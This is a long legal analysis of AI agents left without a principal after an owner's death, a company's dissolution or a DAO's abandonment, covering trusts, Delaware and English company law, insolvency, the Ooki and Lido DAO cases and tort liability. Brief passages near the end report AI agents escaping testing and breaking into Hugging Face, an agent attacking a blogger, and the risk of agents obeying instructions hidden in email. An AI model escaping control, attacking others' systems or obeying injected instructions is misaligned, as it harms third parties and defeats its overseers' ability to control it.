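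The second problem was fairness. A trustee may have to choose between a widow who unexpectedly needs more income and the children who will inherit whatever is left. Solum suggested using AI only for trusts with a single beneficiary, or writing terms that ruled out such requests. Lawsuits were the third problem, because a trustee has to decide when to settle and judge whether the lawyers are wasting money. The trust could bring in a human during the case. Solum also noted that human trustees often make these decisions badly.

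A further objection to these arrangements is that the human who takes over in an emergency is the real trustee. Solum replied by comparing the AI to a friend who agrees to run a simple trust on the understanding that somebody else will replace him if there is litigation. If no dispute arises, nobody would say that an unidentified lawyer had been the trustee all along. Similarly, if an AI ran thousands of trusts and needed help with only a few, it would be odd to call the human substitute the trustee of all of them.

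He concluded cautiously that an AI would need to cope with surprises, questions of fairness and litigation before it could serve as a trustee at all, because the law he described had no category of trustee for simple trusts only. He thought an AI that passed the Turing Test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, would be more than competent. Lawmakers could create a limited kind of trusteeship for less capable systems, but not if an unexpected lawsuit would leave the trust with nobody in charge.

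### Which objections still hold

The objection that an AI lacks the judgement to be a trustee is much weaker than it was in 1992, when Solum thought that an AI able to handle complex new situations would not arrive soon. Current language models can recognise that a revolution has made a bond worthless, explain the competing interests of a widow and her children, and compare a settlement offer with the likely cost of a trial.

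Brown is more sceptical and thinks some of the subtler decisions in English trust cases are beyond AI's current capabilities. One example is *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), about an estate that held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company with a hotel worth about £3 million. One beneficiary asked for the 46/80 of the shares he was entitled to, which would have given him control of the company and made his shares worth more than 46/80 of the total value. The court instead ordered a sale of all the shares so that everyone received a fair proportion of the money.

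This example shows why dividing property equally can be unfair, but it doesn't show a limit of AI, because the premium for a controlling stake is a standard idea in finance that a current model can readily identify. Reliability is a better reason for caution. An agent that gives the right answer in a test may give a wrong one on the thousandth trust, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email.

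The responsibility objection has held up better, and some of Solum's replies to it now look weaker. He assumed that the program could not steal, though he conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information from other AIs. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face during a test, which makes that exception hard to dismiss. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that liability cannot deter AI agents and that they cannot fulfil a human agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

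The insurance reply also has a problem, because AI trustees may cost more to insure than human ones. Few human trustees make the same mistake on the same day, so insurers can cover them cheaply. Claudio Zucca points out in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) that many AI entities may run on one model, so that a single defect harms all their victims at once. Suppose 10,000 trusts each have a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $5 million. If one defect causes all of them, the insurer will usually pay nothing but has a 1% chance of owing $500 million. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital and will charge for it.

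McCullagh raises a more basic objection than either of these in an abstract that Solum posted: without legal personality, an AI cannot hold title or owe duties, however good its judgement. Solum recognised this, since he asked whether lawmakers should grant the necessary legal status. McCullagh is describing current law, and he is very probably right about it.

A settlor who names an AI as trustee today would not get an AI trustee. Under section 704 of the Uniform Trust Code, a vacancy arises if the person named as trustee does not exist. A court would probably apply that rule to software and appoint a person or company instead, unless the settlor clearly wanted the trust to exist only if the AI could run it.

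Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, describes an AI trained on the settlor's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions to predict what she would have wanted. A limited liability company would be the legal trustee, and its rules could require its human manager to follow the AI's directions. Murphy presents the manager as a safeguard against errors, but the manager could correct the AI only if allowed to refuse its directions, and would then be exercising the judgement that the settlor wanted to leave to the AI. Beneficiaries could at least sue the company, although it might have few assets of its own.

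### A trust for a purpose instead of a person

A settlor may also want to leave money to keep an agent running after her death, rather than to anyone in particular. Suppose the café's owner has an agent that maintains a free online archive of coffee recipes. An ordinary private trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court if the trustee misuses the money, and an AI agent cannot be a beneficiary because it has no legal rights.

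Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code allows a noncharitable trust that has a lawful purpose but no identifiable beneficiary. The trustee would own the agent's computer and accounts and pay its bills. This is much safer than giving the agent a wallet and leaving it alone, because the agent would still have a principal. A wallet that only the agent can open is hard to reconcile with a trustee's duty to take control of the trust's property and protect it.

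The settlor can name an enforcer, a person with the right to sue the trustee if the money is spent outside the trust's purpose. If she names nobody, a court can appoint someone, but no one may have a reason to ask. Her heirs are an awkward choice because, under section 409, money that a court finds unnecessary for the purpose returns to the settlor or her successors. Heirs therefore have a good reason to object to overspending, but they also gain if the project shrinks.

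The model text allows enforcement for at most 21 years, although states can choose another period. At the earlier figure of about a dollar an hour, running the recipe agent for the full term would cost $183,960, ignoring fees, inflation and investment returns. If the owner left $500,000, a court could decide that the other $316,040 was excess. An agent told only to make as much money as possible would suit such a trust poorly, because its profits would have no intended use and a court might not accept endless accumulation as a valid purpose.

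English law is stricter and generally refuses to uphold private purpose trusts, with a few old exceptions such as the care of a particular animal or the upkeep of a grave. An English settlor could instead leave money to a person or company willing to run the agent. Delaware and the Cayman Islands are more permissive than the model American text, and both allow purpose trusts with no time limit. The Cayman Islands does so under its STAR regime, which requires an enforcer and a locally licensed or registered trust company as a trustee.

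A trust that can last forever needs a carefully described purpose. A trust for a dog ends when the dog dies, but an AI agent has no natural lifespan. After ten years, the trustee may have replaced the agent's model, its memory and every computer it runs on, and a court could struggle to decide whether it was still the agent the settlor meant. It would be better to fund a purpose, such as maintaining a recipe archive, and let the trustee choose the software. The trustee could then switch off a faulty agent without ending the trust.

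## Agents of dissolved companies and abandoned online organisations

If the café's owner had run it through a company, the company would have been the agent's principal and would have survived her death. Companies usually close through a process that takes months or years, with someone responsible for paying the debts, so a company's agent should be less likely to lose its principal without warning. But the process works only if someone remembers to switch the agent off, and some online groups never begin one.

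### Three more years in Delaware

A Delaware corporation usually dissolves when its directors propose it, its shareholders approve and it files a certificate with the state. Under section 278, one of the dissolution rules in the Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, the corporation continues to exist for three years after dissolution, or longer if the Court of Chancery orders it. During that time it can sue and be sued, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute the rest, but it may not carry on its old business. The court repeated that limit in *In re Citadel* (reproduced on Justia).

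Section 278 allows the dissolved café to sell its last beans as part of winding up, but forbids it from buying more to keep the shelves full, which is what a stock-ordering agent does. The wholesaler would see no difference between an order placed the day before dissolution and one placed the day after.

Section 3.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency has a separate rule for principals that are not individuals. A human buyer acting for such a principal loses actual authority when the principal ceases to exist or begins a process that will end its existence, unless other law preserves the authority. Unlike a dead person's agent, the buyer can lose authority without having notice. Company statutes normally preserve the buyer's authority for winding-up tasks only. A wholesaler who had not heard about the dissolution could still rely on the buyer's apparent authority, as after a death.

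The corporation still exists for three years after dissolution, so an AI agent's acts can be attributed to it during that time. The corporation could object that the order was not part of winding up, but the wholesaler would have a strong reply if the directors had left the agent switched on.

Delaware also has an elaborate optional procedure for settling claims:

1. The corporation writes to known claimants and publishes a notice, with a deadline at least 60 days away. A claimant who received actual notice and misses the deadline loses the claim.
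2. If the corporation rejects a claim, the claimant has 120 days to sue.
3. The corporation offers security to people whose contractual claims depend on future events.
4. It asks the Court of Chancery how much to set aside for claims that have not yet arisen but are likely to, on the facts it knows, within five years of dissolution. The court can extend this to ten years.
5. It pays or provides for the claims, then distributes what is left to the shareholders.

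A corporation that does not want to go to court can adopt its own plan of distribution under section 281(b). The plan must make reasonable provision for claims that, based on the facts the corporation knows, are likely to arise within ten years. Directors who comply with either procedure are not personally liable to claimants.

The directors should take into account any agent that still has working logins. If they know about one, they have to estimate what it might do or, much more easily, turn it off. If everyone has honestly forgotten the agent, the directors can argue that nothing they knew made the harm likely. This rewards forgetfulness, though directors whose company pays for the agent every month would have trouble making that argument.

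Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states follow, a dissolved corporation continues to exist to wind up its affairs, with no three-year limit. It can publish a notice under section 14.07 that cuts off unknown claims unless the claimant sues within three years of publication, although some states have chosen a different period. The section expressly covers claims based on events after dissolution, which Delaware's text addresses less directly.

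Shareholders who discover that a forgotten agent has been making money may want to revive the corporation. They can generally revoke a voluntary dissolution within three years under section 311 of the Delaware Code, *Revocation of voluntary dissolution; restoration of expired certificate of incorporation*.

### $100,000 paid out, then $50,000 of harm

Suppose a small Delaware corporation uses an AI agent to maintain websites for other businesses. The corporation pays its known debts, distributes its last $100,000 to two shareholders in a 60/40 split, and dissolves. Nobody cancels the agent's login to a former client's online shop. Fourteen months later, the agent deletes the shop's product database, and the client loses $50,000.

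The client first needs a claim against the corporation. The corporation still exists at month 14, so the client can sue it and can serve the papers on Delaware's Secretary of State, whom every dissolving corporation must appoint for that purpose. The client's best argument is that the corporation was negligent in leaving the agent with a working login when it closed down. That negligence would have occurred before or during the winding up, even though the damage came later. Delaware's procedures require dissolving corporations to provide for some claims that arise after dissolution, so such claims are possible. The claim would be much weaker if the client could point only to something the software did by itself fourteen months later, with no human fault behind it.

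The corporation has no money left, so the client turns to the shareholders. Under section 282, a shareholder who received a proper distribution owes no more than a proportionate share of the claim, and never more than the amount received. The larger shareholder owes up to $30,000 and the smaller one up to $20,000. If the smaller shareholder is bankrupt, the client cannot collect that $20,000 from the larger one.

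| What happened | Shareholder who received $60,000 | Shareholder who received $40,000 | Most the client can collect from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper distribution, client sues within three years | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| The same, but the harm is $150,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Directors ignored the rules on providing for claims | Perhaps the whole $50,000 | Perhaps $40,000 | $50,000 |
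| Full court procedure, client sues in year four | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Corporation's own plan, client sues in year four | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000, if the claim is still in time |

The third row is an inference from the wording. The proportionate limit protects only shareholders whose money came through one of the two procedures, while the cap at the amount received applies to all shareholders. The directors would also lose their statutory protection, and the client could try to hold them personally liable.

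As the last two rows show, when a corporation uses the full court procedure, section 282(b) frees its shareholders from any claim on which nobody has sued within the three years. Shareholders of a corporation that used its own plan do not get this protection.

Suing the corporation itself also becomes harder once the three-year winding-up period ends. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013) concerned a plastering company that had installed asbestos and dissolved in 1999. As Stigi and Hill explain, the court found no general time limit on outsiders' claims against a dissolved corporation, but held that after the winding-up period the corporation can act only through a receiver or trustee appointed by the Court of Chancery. The court also treated an insurance policy as property that could justify such an appointment. If the corporation has no assets, a Chancery ruling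 published by Delaware Courts suggests that a claimant cannot use a receiver to get around the three-year limit. An old liability policy may therefore be the corporation's most valuable remaining asset for a client who discovers the damage late.

If the agent makes a new contract in year four, the supplier is in a worse position than the client whose database was deleted, because the client can trace its loss to the corporation's earlier carelessness. The supplier needs a corporation that could make a contract that day, and none exists unless the court has extended the winding up.

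### What passes to the Crown

The break is sharper in England, where dissolution is normally the last step. Under section 1012 of the *Companies Act 2006*, everything a company still owns at dissolution becomes *bona vacantia* and belongs to the Crown, except property it held on trust for someone else. In most of England and Wales, the Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer, handles this property. The company's debts do not pass to the Crown; according to the Government Legal Department's *Bona vacantia dissolved companies (BVC1)* (2022), they normally cease to exist.

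A running agent is not a single piece of property, so whether it passes depends on its parts.

| Part of the agent | Does it pass to the Crown? | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Code, prompts and records the company wrote | Yes, including the copyright | The Crown may sell them or give them up |
| The company's own computer | Yes | It may keep running wherever it stands |
| Bank balance | Yes | The bank should pay it to the Crown |
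| Cryptocurrency wallet | Very probably | The Crown needs the private key to move the money |
| Model and cloud accounts | The benefit of the contracts, if their terms let it survive | The provider may close them, or go on charging a card |
| Customers' money held on trust | No | The customers keep their claim to it |

The government guidance *Send a cash balance to the Treasury Solicitor (CB1)* asks for cash balances to go to the Crown as soon as possible, so an agent that depends on the company's bank account will soon run out of money. English courts have also treated cryptocurrency as property for several years, and the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removed one of the main technical objections to doing so. But owning the cryptocurrency in a company's wallet does not give the Crown the private key needed to spend it. If only the agent's software holds the key, the agent could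 go on spending what is now the Crown's money.

This does not make the Crown the agent's principal. The Crown did not set the agent up, gives it no instructions and probably does not know it exists. Under its guidance, the Government Legal Department will not pay a dissolved company's liabilities, or manage or insure its property. The department usually gives up assets that are disputed or worth little.

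Disclaimer, the procedure by which the Crown gives up property, even discourages officials from stepping in. Disclaimed property is treated as never having passed to the Crown. The Treasury Solicitor can disclaim property within three years of learning that the Crown may own it, but can lose that power by "taking possession". An official who took over a harmful agent's wallet to stop it spending might therefore commit the Crown to keeping the wallet. A short exception for emergency shutdowns would solve the problem, but the act has none.

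After a disclaimer, someone with an interest in the property can ask a court to transfer it to them. So can a person who is still liable for it, such as a former director who personally guaranteed the rent on the agent's server.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes a more active solution for AI systems whose owners nobody can trace. If the system runs on a server that one person uses exclusively, that person should own it. If it runs on a large cloud service, ownership should go to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody, and a bounty should be offered if the system is not worth claiming. The proposal would give people a reason to look for abandoned agents, which the English rules do not. It would also reward people for breaking into systems whose owners might only be slow to answer, so a safe version would need public notice and a waiting period.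 For a dissolved English company, it would conflict with the Crown's existing title.

### Bringing the company back

A creditor can still try to recover a debt from a dissolved company by asking a court to restore the company to the register, according to the government guidance *Claiming money or property from a dissolved company*. The usual time limit is six years from dissolution, with an exception for personal injury claims.

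A restored company is treated as having existed all along. Suppose the café company dissolved in March and its agent ordered $1,200 worth of beans in May, when there was no company to buy them. If the company is restored in September, the wholesaler can argue that it owes the $1,200. The company also recovers its property from the Crown, but if the Crown has already sold the property, the sale stands and the company receives the proceeds, less costs, under section 1034, reproduced in *Effect of restoration to the register where property has vested*. Restoration gives the agent its principal back, but it is worth the legal fees only if the company has assets or insurance.

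### When the company is insolvent

If a company cannot pay its debts, a liquidator in England or a trustee in a US Chapter 7 bankruptcy takes control. Their basic duty is to collect the company's property, turn it into money and pay the creditors. No statute mentions AI agents, but an agent that can spend the company's money is property the liquidator or trustee has to secure, like a van or a cheque book. The first tasks are to change the passwords, move the contents of the agent's wallet and find out what it has recently bought.

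Insolvency law is unusually good at undoing payments that an agent makes after proceedings begin. In an English compulsory winding up, a transfer of the company's property after the date of the petition is void unless a court approves it. An American trustee can similarly recover many unauthorised transfers made after the bankruptcy filing. These rules depend on the date of the transfer, not the agent's authority or state of mind, so they work as well for payments made by software as for those made by a dishonest manager. They are less useful when the money has gone to an anonymous wallet.

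An office-holder may reasonably keep a useful agent running for a while, for example to sell perishable stock. If the office-holder negligently lets the agent cause harm, the victim may be paid before the company's ordinary creditors. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a fire spread from a bankrupt company's building because the receiver running the business was negligent. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the neighbours' claims as a cost of the bankruptcy, which gave them this priority. Suppose a company has $50,000 and old debts of $100,000, and its trustee negligently lets an agent cause $20,000 of damage. If a court followed *Reading*, the victim would receive the full $20,000 and the old creditors would share $30,000, or 30 cents on the dollar instead of the 50 they would have received without the damage.

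Office-holders can also give up property that costs more than it is worth. This is dangerous when the property is an agent, because abandoning software legally does not stop it running. American law limits this power. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic oil in breach of state laws protecting the public from identified hazards. A court could extend this to an agent known to be attacking other people's computers, if a suitable law prohibited leaving it running. English law is more permissive. In *Re Celtic Extraction* (1999), the Court of Appeal allowed liquidators to disclaim waste-management licences, and with them the obligations to look after the sites.

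It is nearly always better to shut the agent down or sell it. A buyer can acquire the code, any model the company trained, the instructions and perhaps the records of past work. The accounts are harder to sell because most providers restrict transfers, and privacy law may limit the sale of customers' data. Before the handover, the office-holder should cancel every old credential so that the buyer's agent cannot place orders in the insolvent company's name.

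### Companies that lapse by accident

Many companies end because nobody filed the annual paperwork. In England, the registrar writes to the company, publishes a warning and then strikes the company off the register. The owners may not notice, and a business that largely runs itself may keep operating for months.

An agent also makes it easier to break the rules when owners close a company deliberately. It is an offence for directors to apply for a voluntary strike-off if the company has traded in the previous three months. Directors who stop work in January and apply in June may think they have waited long enough, even though the agent was still selling to customers in May. They have a defence if they did not know about the sales and could not reasonably have known.

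Under English law, a struck-off company cannot make contracts. In *Cotronic v Dezonie* (1991), a builder made a contract to carry out work in the name of a company that the registrar had already struck off. The Court of Appeal treated the contract as void but allowed payment for the value of the work. By analogy, a wholesaler who supplied beans on an agent's order could not enforce the price, but could claim the value of the beans from whoever used them.

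Under the Model Business Corporation Act, an American company that is dissolved for missing its filings continues to exist so that it can wind up its affairs. If it is reinstated, the dissolution is treated as if it had never happened. Courts have disagreed about whether reinstatement also releases managers from personal liability for contracts they made while the company was dissolved.

That liability often depends on knowledge. Under section 6.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a person who makes a contract for a principal that they know, or have reason to know, does not exist becomes a party to the contract. Software cannot become a party, so the natural alternative is the person who kept it running. If an owner reads the strike-off notice and lets the agent keep ordering, a court could fairly easily decide that the owner was now using it on their own account. This argument is much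 weaker if the notice went to an old address and the owner never saw it.

Under the Companies Act, the existing liabilities of directors and members continue after strike-off as if the company had not been dissolved. For example, a director who personally told an agent to copy a competitor's customer list remains liable for the copying.

### How a regulator sued Ooki DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) may have no registration to cancel and nobody responsible for winding it up. The best-known American case involved a trading platform rather than an AI agent, but there too the software's operators were hard to identify.

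From 2019 bZeroX, a company founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran software on the Ethereum blockchain that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and direct funds. In August 2021 it transferred the keys to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to use them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform beyond the reach of regulators.

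In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders and sued the DAO on the same day. The DAO had no address, no officers and mostly anonymous members, so the CFTC submitted the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. In October the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) accepted this as valid service.

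Four industry groups, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm, asked the court to reconsider. They argued that a DAO was a technology, not an organisation, and that the CFTC should have found individual members to serve. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He wrote that the platform had allegedly broken federal law and that "someone must be responsible". Token holders had controlled the keys and the treasury, so the CFTC was suing a group of people. Under California law they formed an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose and a common name that fairness requires a court to recognise.

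Service was valid because it was reasonably likely to inform the DAO, and it evidently had, since members discussed the lawsuit in the forum and voted on how to respond. As a precaution, Orrick had also ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens but could no longer vote with them.

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who did would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable. Judge Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) found three violations: illegal trading outside a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered futures broker, and failing to check customers' identities. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514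 per violation.

*Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) also banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website. Since the DAO might ignore this, the order extended to any US web host or domain registrar that received notice. Closing a website doesn't remove code from Ethereum, but Judge Orrick thought it might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

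On the question of who would pay, the CFTC (2023) pointed to its earlier order. That order had found the founders liable, as DAO members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations, even though they had given up the keys.

The case is weaker authority than the CFTC's victory suggests, because no defendant contested the facts. It is also a poor guide to a DAO that everyone has left, because Ooki's members were still reading the forum when the papers arrived. If an abandoned DAO's agent caused harm, a court might still accept a forum post as the best available notice, but there might be nobody left to read it or to use the keys needed to carry out the court's order.

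### When the members drift away

A DAO that does business for profit without a company or similar legal structure may be a general partnership, whatever its founders intended. Each partner in a general partnership can owe the whole debt. If the website company's two shareholders had been partners, the client with the deleted database could have demanded the full $50,000 from either of them, even if neither had ever received a payment.

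Courts have not settled who counts as a partner. In an earlier case over losses on the same bZx software, a California federal court took a very broad view under which anyone who held the governance token at the relevant time could be liable, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. Orrick also took a broad view of Ooki's membership, though only for the purpose of service. He thought people who held tokens without voting them still seemed to be part of the DAO.

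In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered Samuels's narrower theory that Lido's partners were the token holders who could meaningfully take part in running it. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to help validate Ethereum transactions and keeps part of the reward. Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens, sold them at a loss and sued, claiming that Lido should have registered them as securities. Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the claims against the investors Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly to proceed because the complaint described their role in governance. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, which had allegedly done little more than buy tokens.

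A company called Dolphin CL appeared in the case to argue that Lido was only autonomous software that nobody could sue. Chhabria disagreed because, on the facts alleged, Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees. DL News reported that the decision only lets the case go ahead and sets no precedent.

Dolphin's argument would be stronger for an abandoned DAO. If nobody has voted for two years, there are no staff and an AI agent trades with what remains in the treasury, the activity looks much more like software running by itself. The best answer is that people created the business, funded the agent and left without closing the business. A victim could then sue those people for what they did before leaving, if the victim could find them.

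A member who loses interest probably remains exposed to liability, since on the broad view of membership someone who forgets about a token is still a partner. Selling the token is safer, but a former partner is still liable for debts from before they left. Under California's partnership statute, they can also be liable for deals made within two years after they leave, if the other party reasonably believed they were still a partner. That would rarely apply to an anonymous token holder, but could easily apply to a well-known investor whose name stayed on the website.

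Members can avoid much of this by giving the DAO a legal form. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies, which generally protects members' own money. Such a DAO dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year. This rule makes sense when members have drifted away, because it sets a point at which winding up should begin.

Wyoming's rule that a DAO dissolves after a year of inactivity is hard to apply when the DAO runs an AI agent. If the agent's trades count as actions of the DAO, one purchase a month could indefinitely prevent the dissolution of an organisation with no active members. If only human decisions count, the DAO dissolves after a year without one, but the agent goes on trading and someone still has to notice and wind up the DAO. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better. Wyoming could adopt it explicitly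 by counting only members' votes or decisions, and the DAO's own code could suspend the agent's spending after, say, ninety days without one.

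## Liability of developers, hosts and new owners when no principal is left

Suppose the dissolved Delaware corporation's website agent has deleted the former client's database, and both shareholders are now bankrupt. The client has not recovered its $50,000 loss. It could still pursue the company that trained the AI model, the firm that sold the agent, the companies that host the agent or handle its money, and anyone who has since taken control of it. None of them had a contract with the client, so it needs a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which usually requires proving that someone was careless.

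### Deploying an agent with no plan for its owner's death

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a kind of damage the law compensates. An owner may fail to take reasonable care by giving an agent money and logins but no end date, no spending limit and nobody else who can stop it. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it, because published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions.

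American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, following *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose an owner has a 1 in 500 chance of dying this year, and an unsupervised agent has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $50,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10, which hardly justifies spending an hour on a shutdown plan. But giving the agent an end date also protects against the owner's illness, lost passwords and forgetfulness. If the chance of losing supervision for any of these reasons, including death, is 1 in 20, the expected harm is $250, and spending an hour on the plan looks like ordinary care. A company's closure is an easier case, because the directors choose the date and can include the agent in their list of things to switch off.

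*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that liability requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, even if the precise way it happens is not. This is its answer to the usual defence that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Damage to a client's website is a foreseeable result of leaving a website agent with a working login, whichever files it deletes. The defence would be much stronger if the café's bean-ordering agent broke into a hospital's computer systems.

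A more serious obstacle is that negligence law in England and the United States generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss. A negligence claim by a wholesaler with an unpaid invoice, or by a stranger who lost money on a trade, would usually fail. The outcome is less certain for the client whose database was deleted, because courts have not settled whether data is property that can be damaged.

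### When the harm comes after the death

A negligence claim is complete only when damage occurs. If the owner was careless in March, died in April and the agent caused damage in May, her executor could argue that there was no claim against her when she died and that a dead person cannot acquire new liabilities.

English law rejects the executor's argument. Under section 1(4) of the Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934, if a person dies before their act or omission causes damage, the law treats the claim as though it had existed before the death. New York's estates statute has a similar rule. These provisions are especially useful when a careless driver dies in a crash that injures someone else, but their wording also covers damage an agent causes weeks after its principal's death. If the principal breached a duty while alive, that breach can therefore support a claim against the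 estate, which ranks with the estate's other debts. The executor's argument would have a better chance in a state without such a provision.

The victim must connect the damage to what the owner did while alive. If the executor found the agent and left it running, the estate could blame the executor, although a court could hold both responsible.

### The model developer

A claim against the model developer would usually rest on careless training or testing, or on a defect in the model as a product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private lawsuit in California, relies on both. In a case about an agent, the victim would have to prove that the model had a dangerous tendency and that this tendency, rather than instructions or tools that someone else added, caused the harm. Even identifying the model may be difficult, since an operator can switch an agent between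 several providers, as the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a blogger, had done.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the fullest treatment in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the taskforce's statement is not legally binding, though English courts have cited its earlier ones.

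According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the taskforce considers a developer or deployer liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the less human input the system needs. *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain.

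These conclusions are consistent, but they put different companies at risk. A company that sells a finished agent for unattended use can foresee that it will sometimes run without supervision. A company that supplies only the model can argue that it didn't choose the agent's tools, spending limit or stopping rule. This is probably its best defence, and it is stronger if the owner ran a downloaded copy of the model on her own computer, because the company then could not switch it off.

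Under the taskforce's approach, a victim cannot rely on vicarious liability, which can make an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing even when the employer is not at fault. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain in *New tech old law part 2* (2026) that this doctrine doesn't extend to an AI tool. The victim therefore needs to show that a person or company was at fault, or that the defendant had a duty it could not delegate.

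### The firm that sold the agent

The agent's vendor is often a better target for liability than the model developer. A vendor with a million customers can expect thousands of them to die this year, even though any single owner may reasonably think that she will not. The vendor also designs the task loop, sends the updates and can usually see when a human last logged in.

In many US states, a victim who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The obvious alternative is an agent that pauses after, say, thirty days without a sign of life from its owner. The vendor could reply that customers buy agents so that they don't have to check them, and that a pause can also do harm, for example by stopping rent payments for someone in hospital. A pause that blocked new commitments but continued existing payments would largely answer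 these objections.

The vendor may also argue that its software is a service and not a product, and American courts have not settled the question. Its contract helps it less, because a stranger whose computer the agent damaged never agreed to it, though a clause limiting damages to a few months' fees may bind the dead customer's estate.

A vendor may do better by blaming the dead owner. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the responsibility for a $50,000 loss to an owner whose estate is empty and 40% to the vendor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the vendor pays the victim $20,000 and the victim recovers nothing else. In a state where the victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party, the vendor owes $50,000 and can't recover the owner's $30,000 share from the estate.

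### Hosts and payment companies

Cloud and payment companies ordinarily have no duty to watch what their customers do. To establish negligence, the victim would need to show more, for example that the company knew about the harm, could easily have stopped it and did nothing. Enyo Law describes a similar exception in English law for someone who could have prevented misuse of an AI system and should have done so.

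A host's best defence is therefore that it did not know what the program was doing. This defence is particularly strong if sealed processors prevent the host from reading the programs it runs, but it weakens once a victim sends the host evidence identifying the machine. A host could still fear that the customer would bring a claim if it suspended the machine and the accusation proved false. Clear terms allowing temporary suspension would reduce that risk.

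Payment companies often assign liability by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan holds customers responsible for losses caused by their AI agents. If the customer died, such a term would presumably make the estate responsible. It would not bind a third party, but to recover losses from the bank, a third party would have to show that the bank acted wrongly in carrying out an apparently valid instruction.

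Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University. She thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. That seems right for a host that ignored a warning, but it is hard to identify a contributing choice by a host that only rented out a computer.

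### California and acts that nobody ordered

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule creates no new claim, so the victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

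That second argument is central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack" and "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

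In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Boone quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', but it weakens any claim that OpenAI could not foresee the problem.

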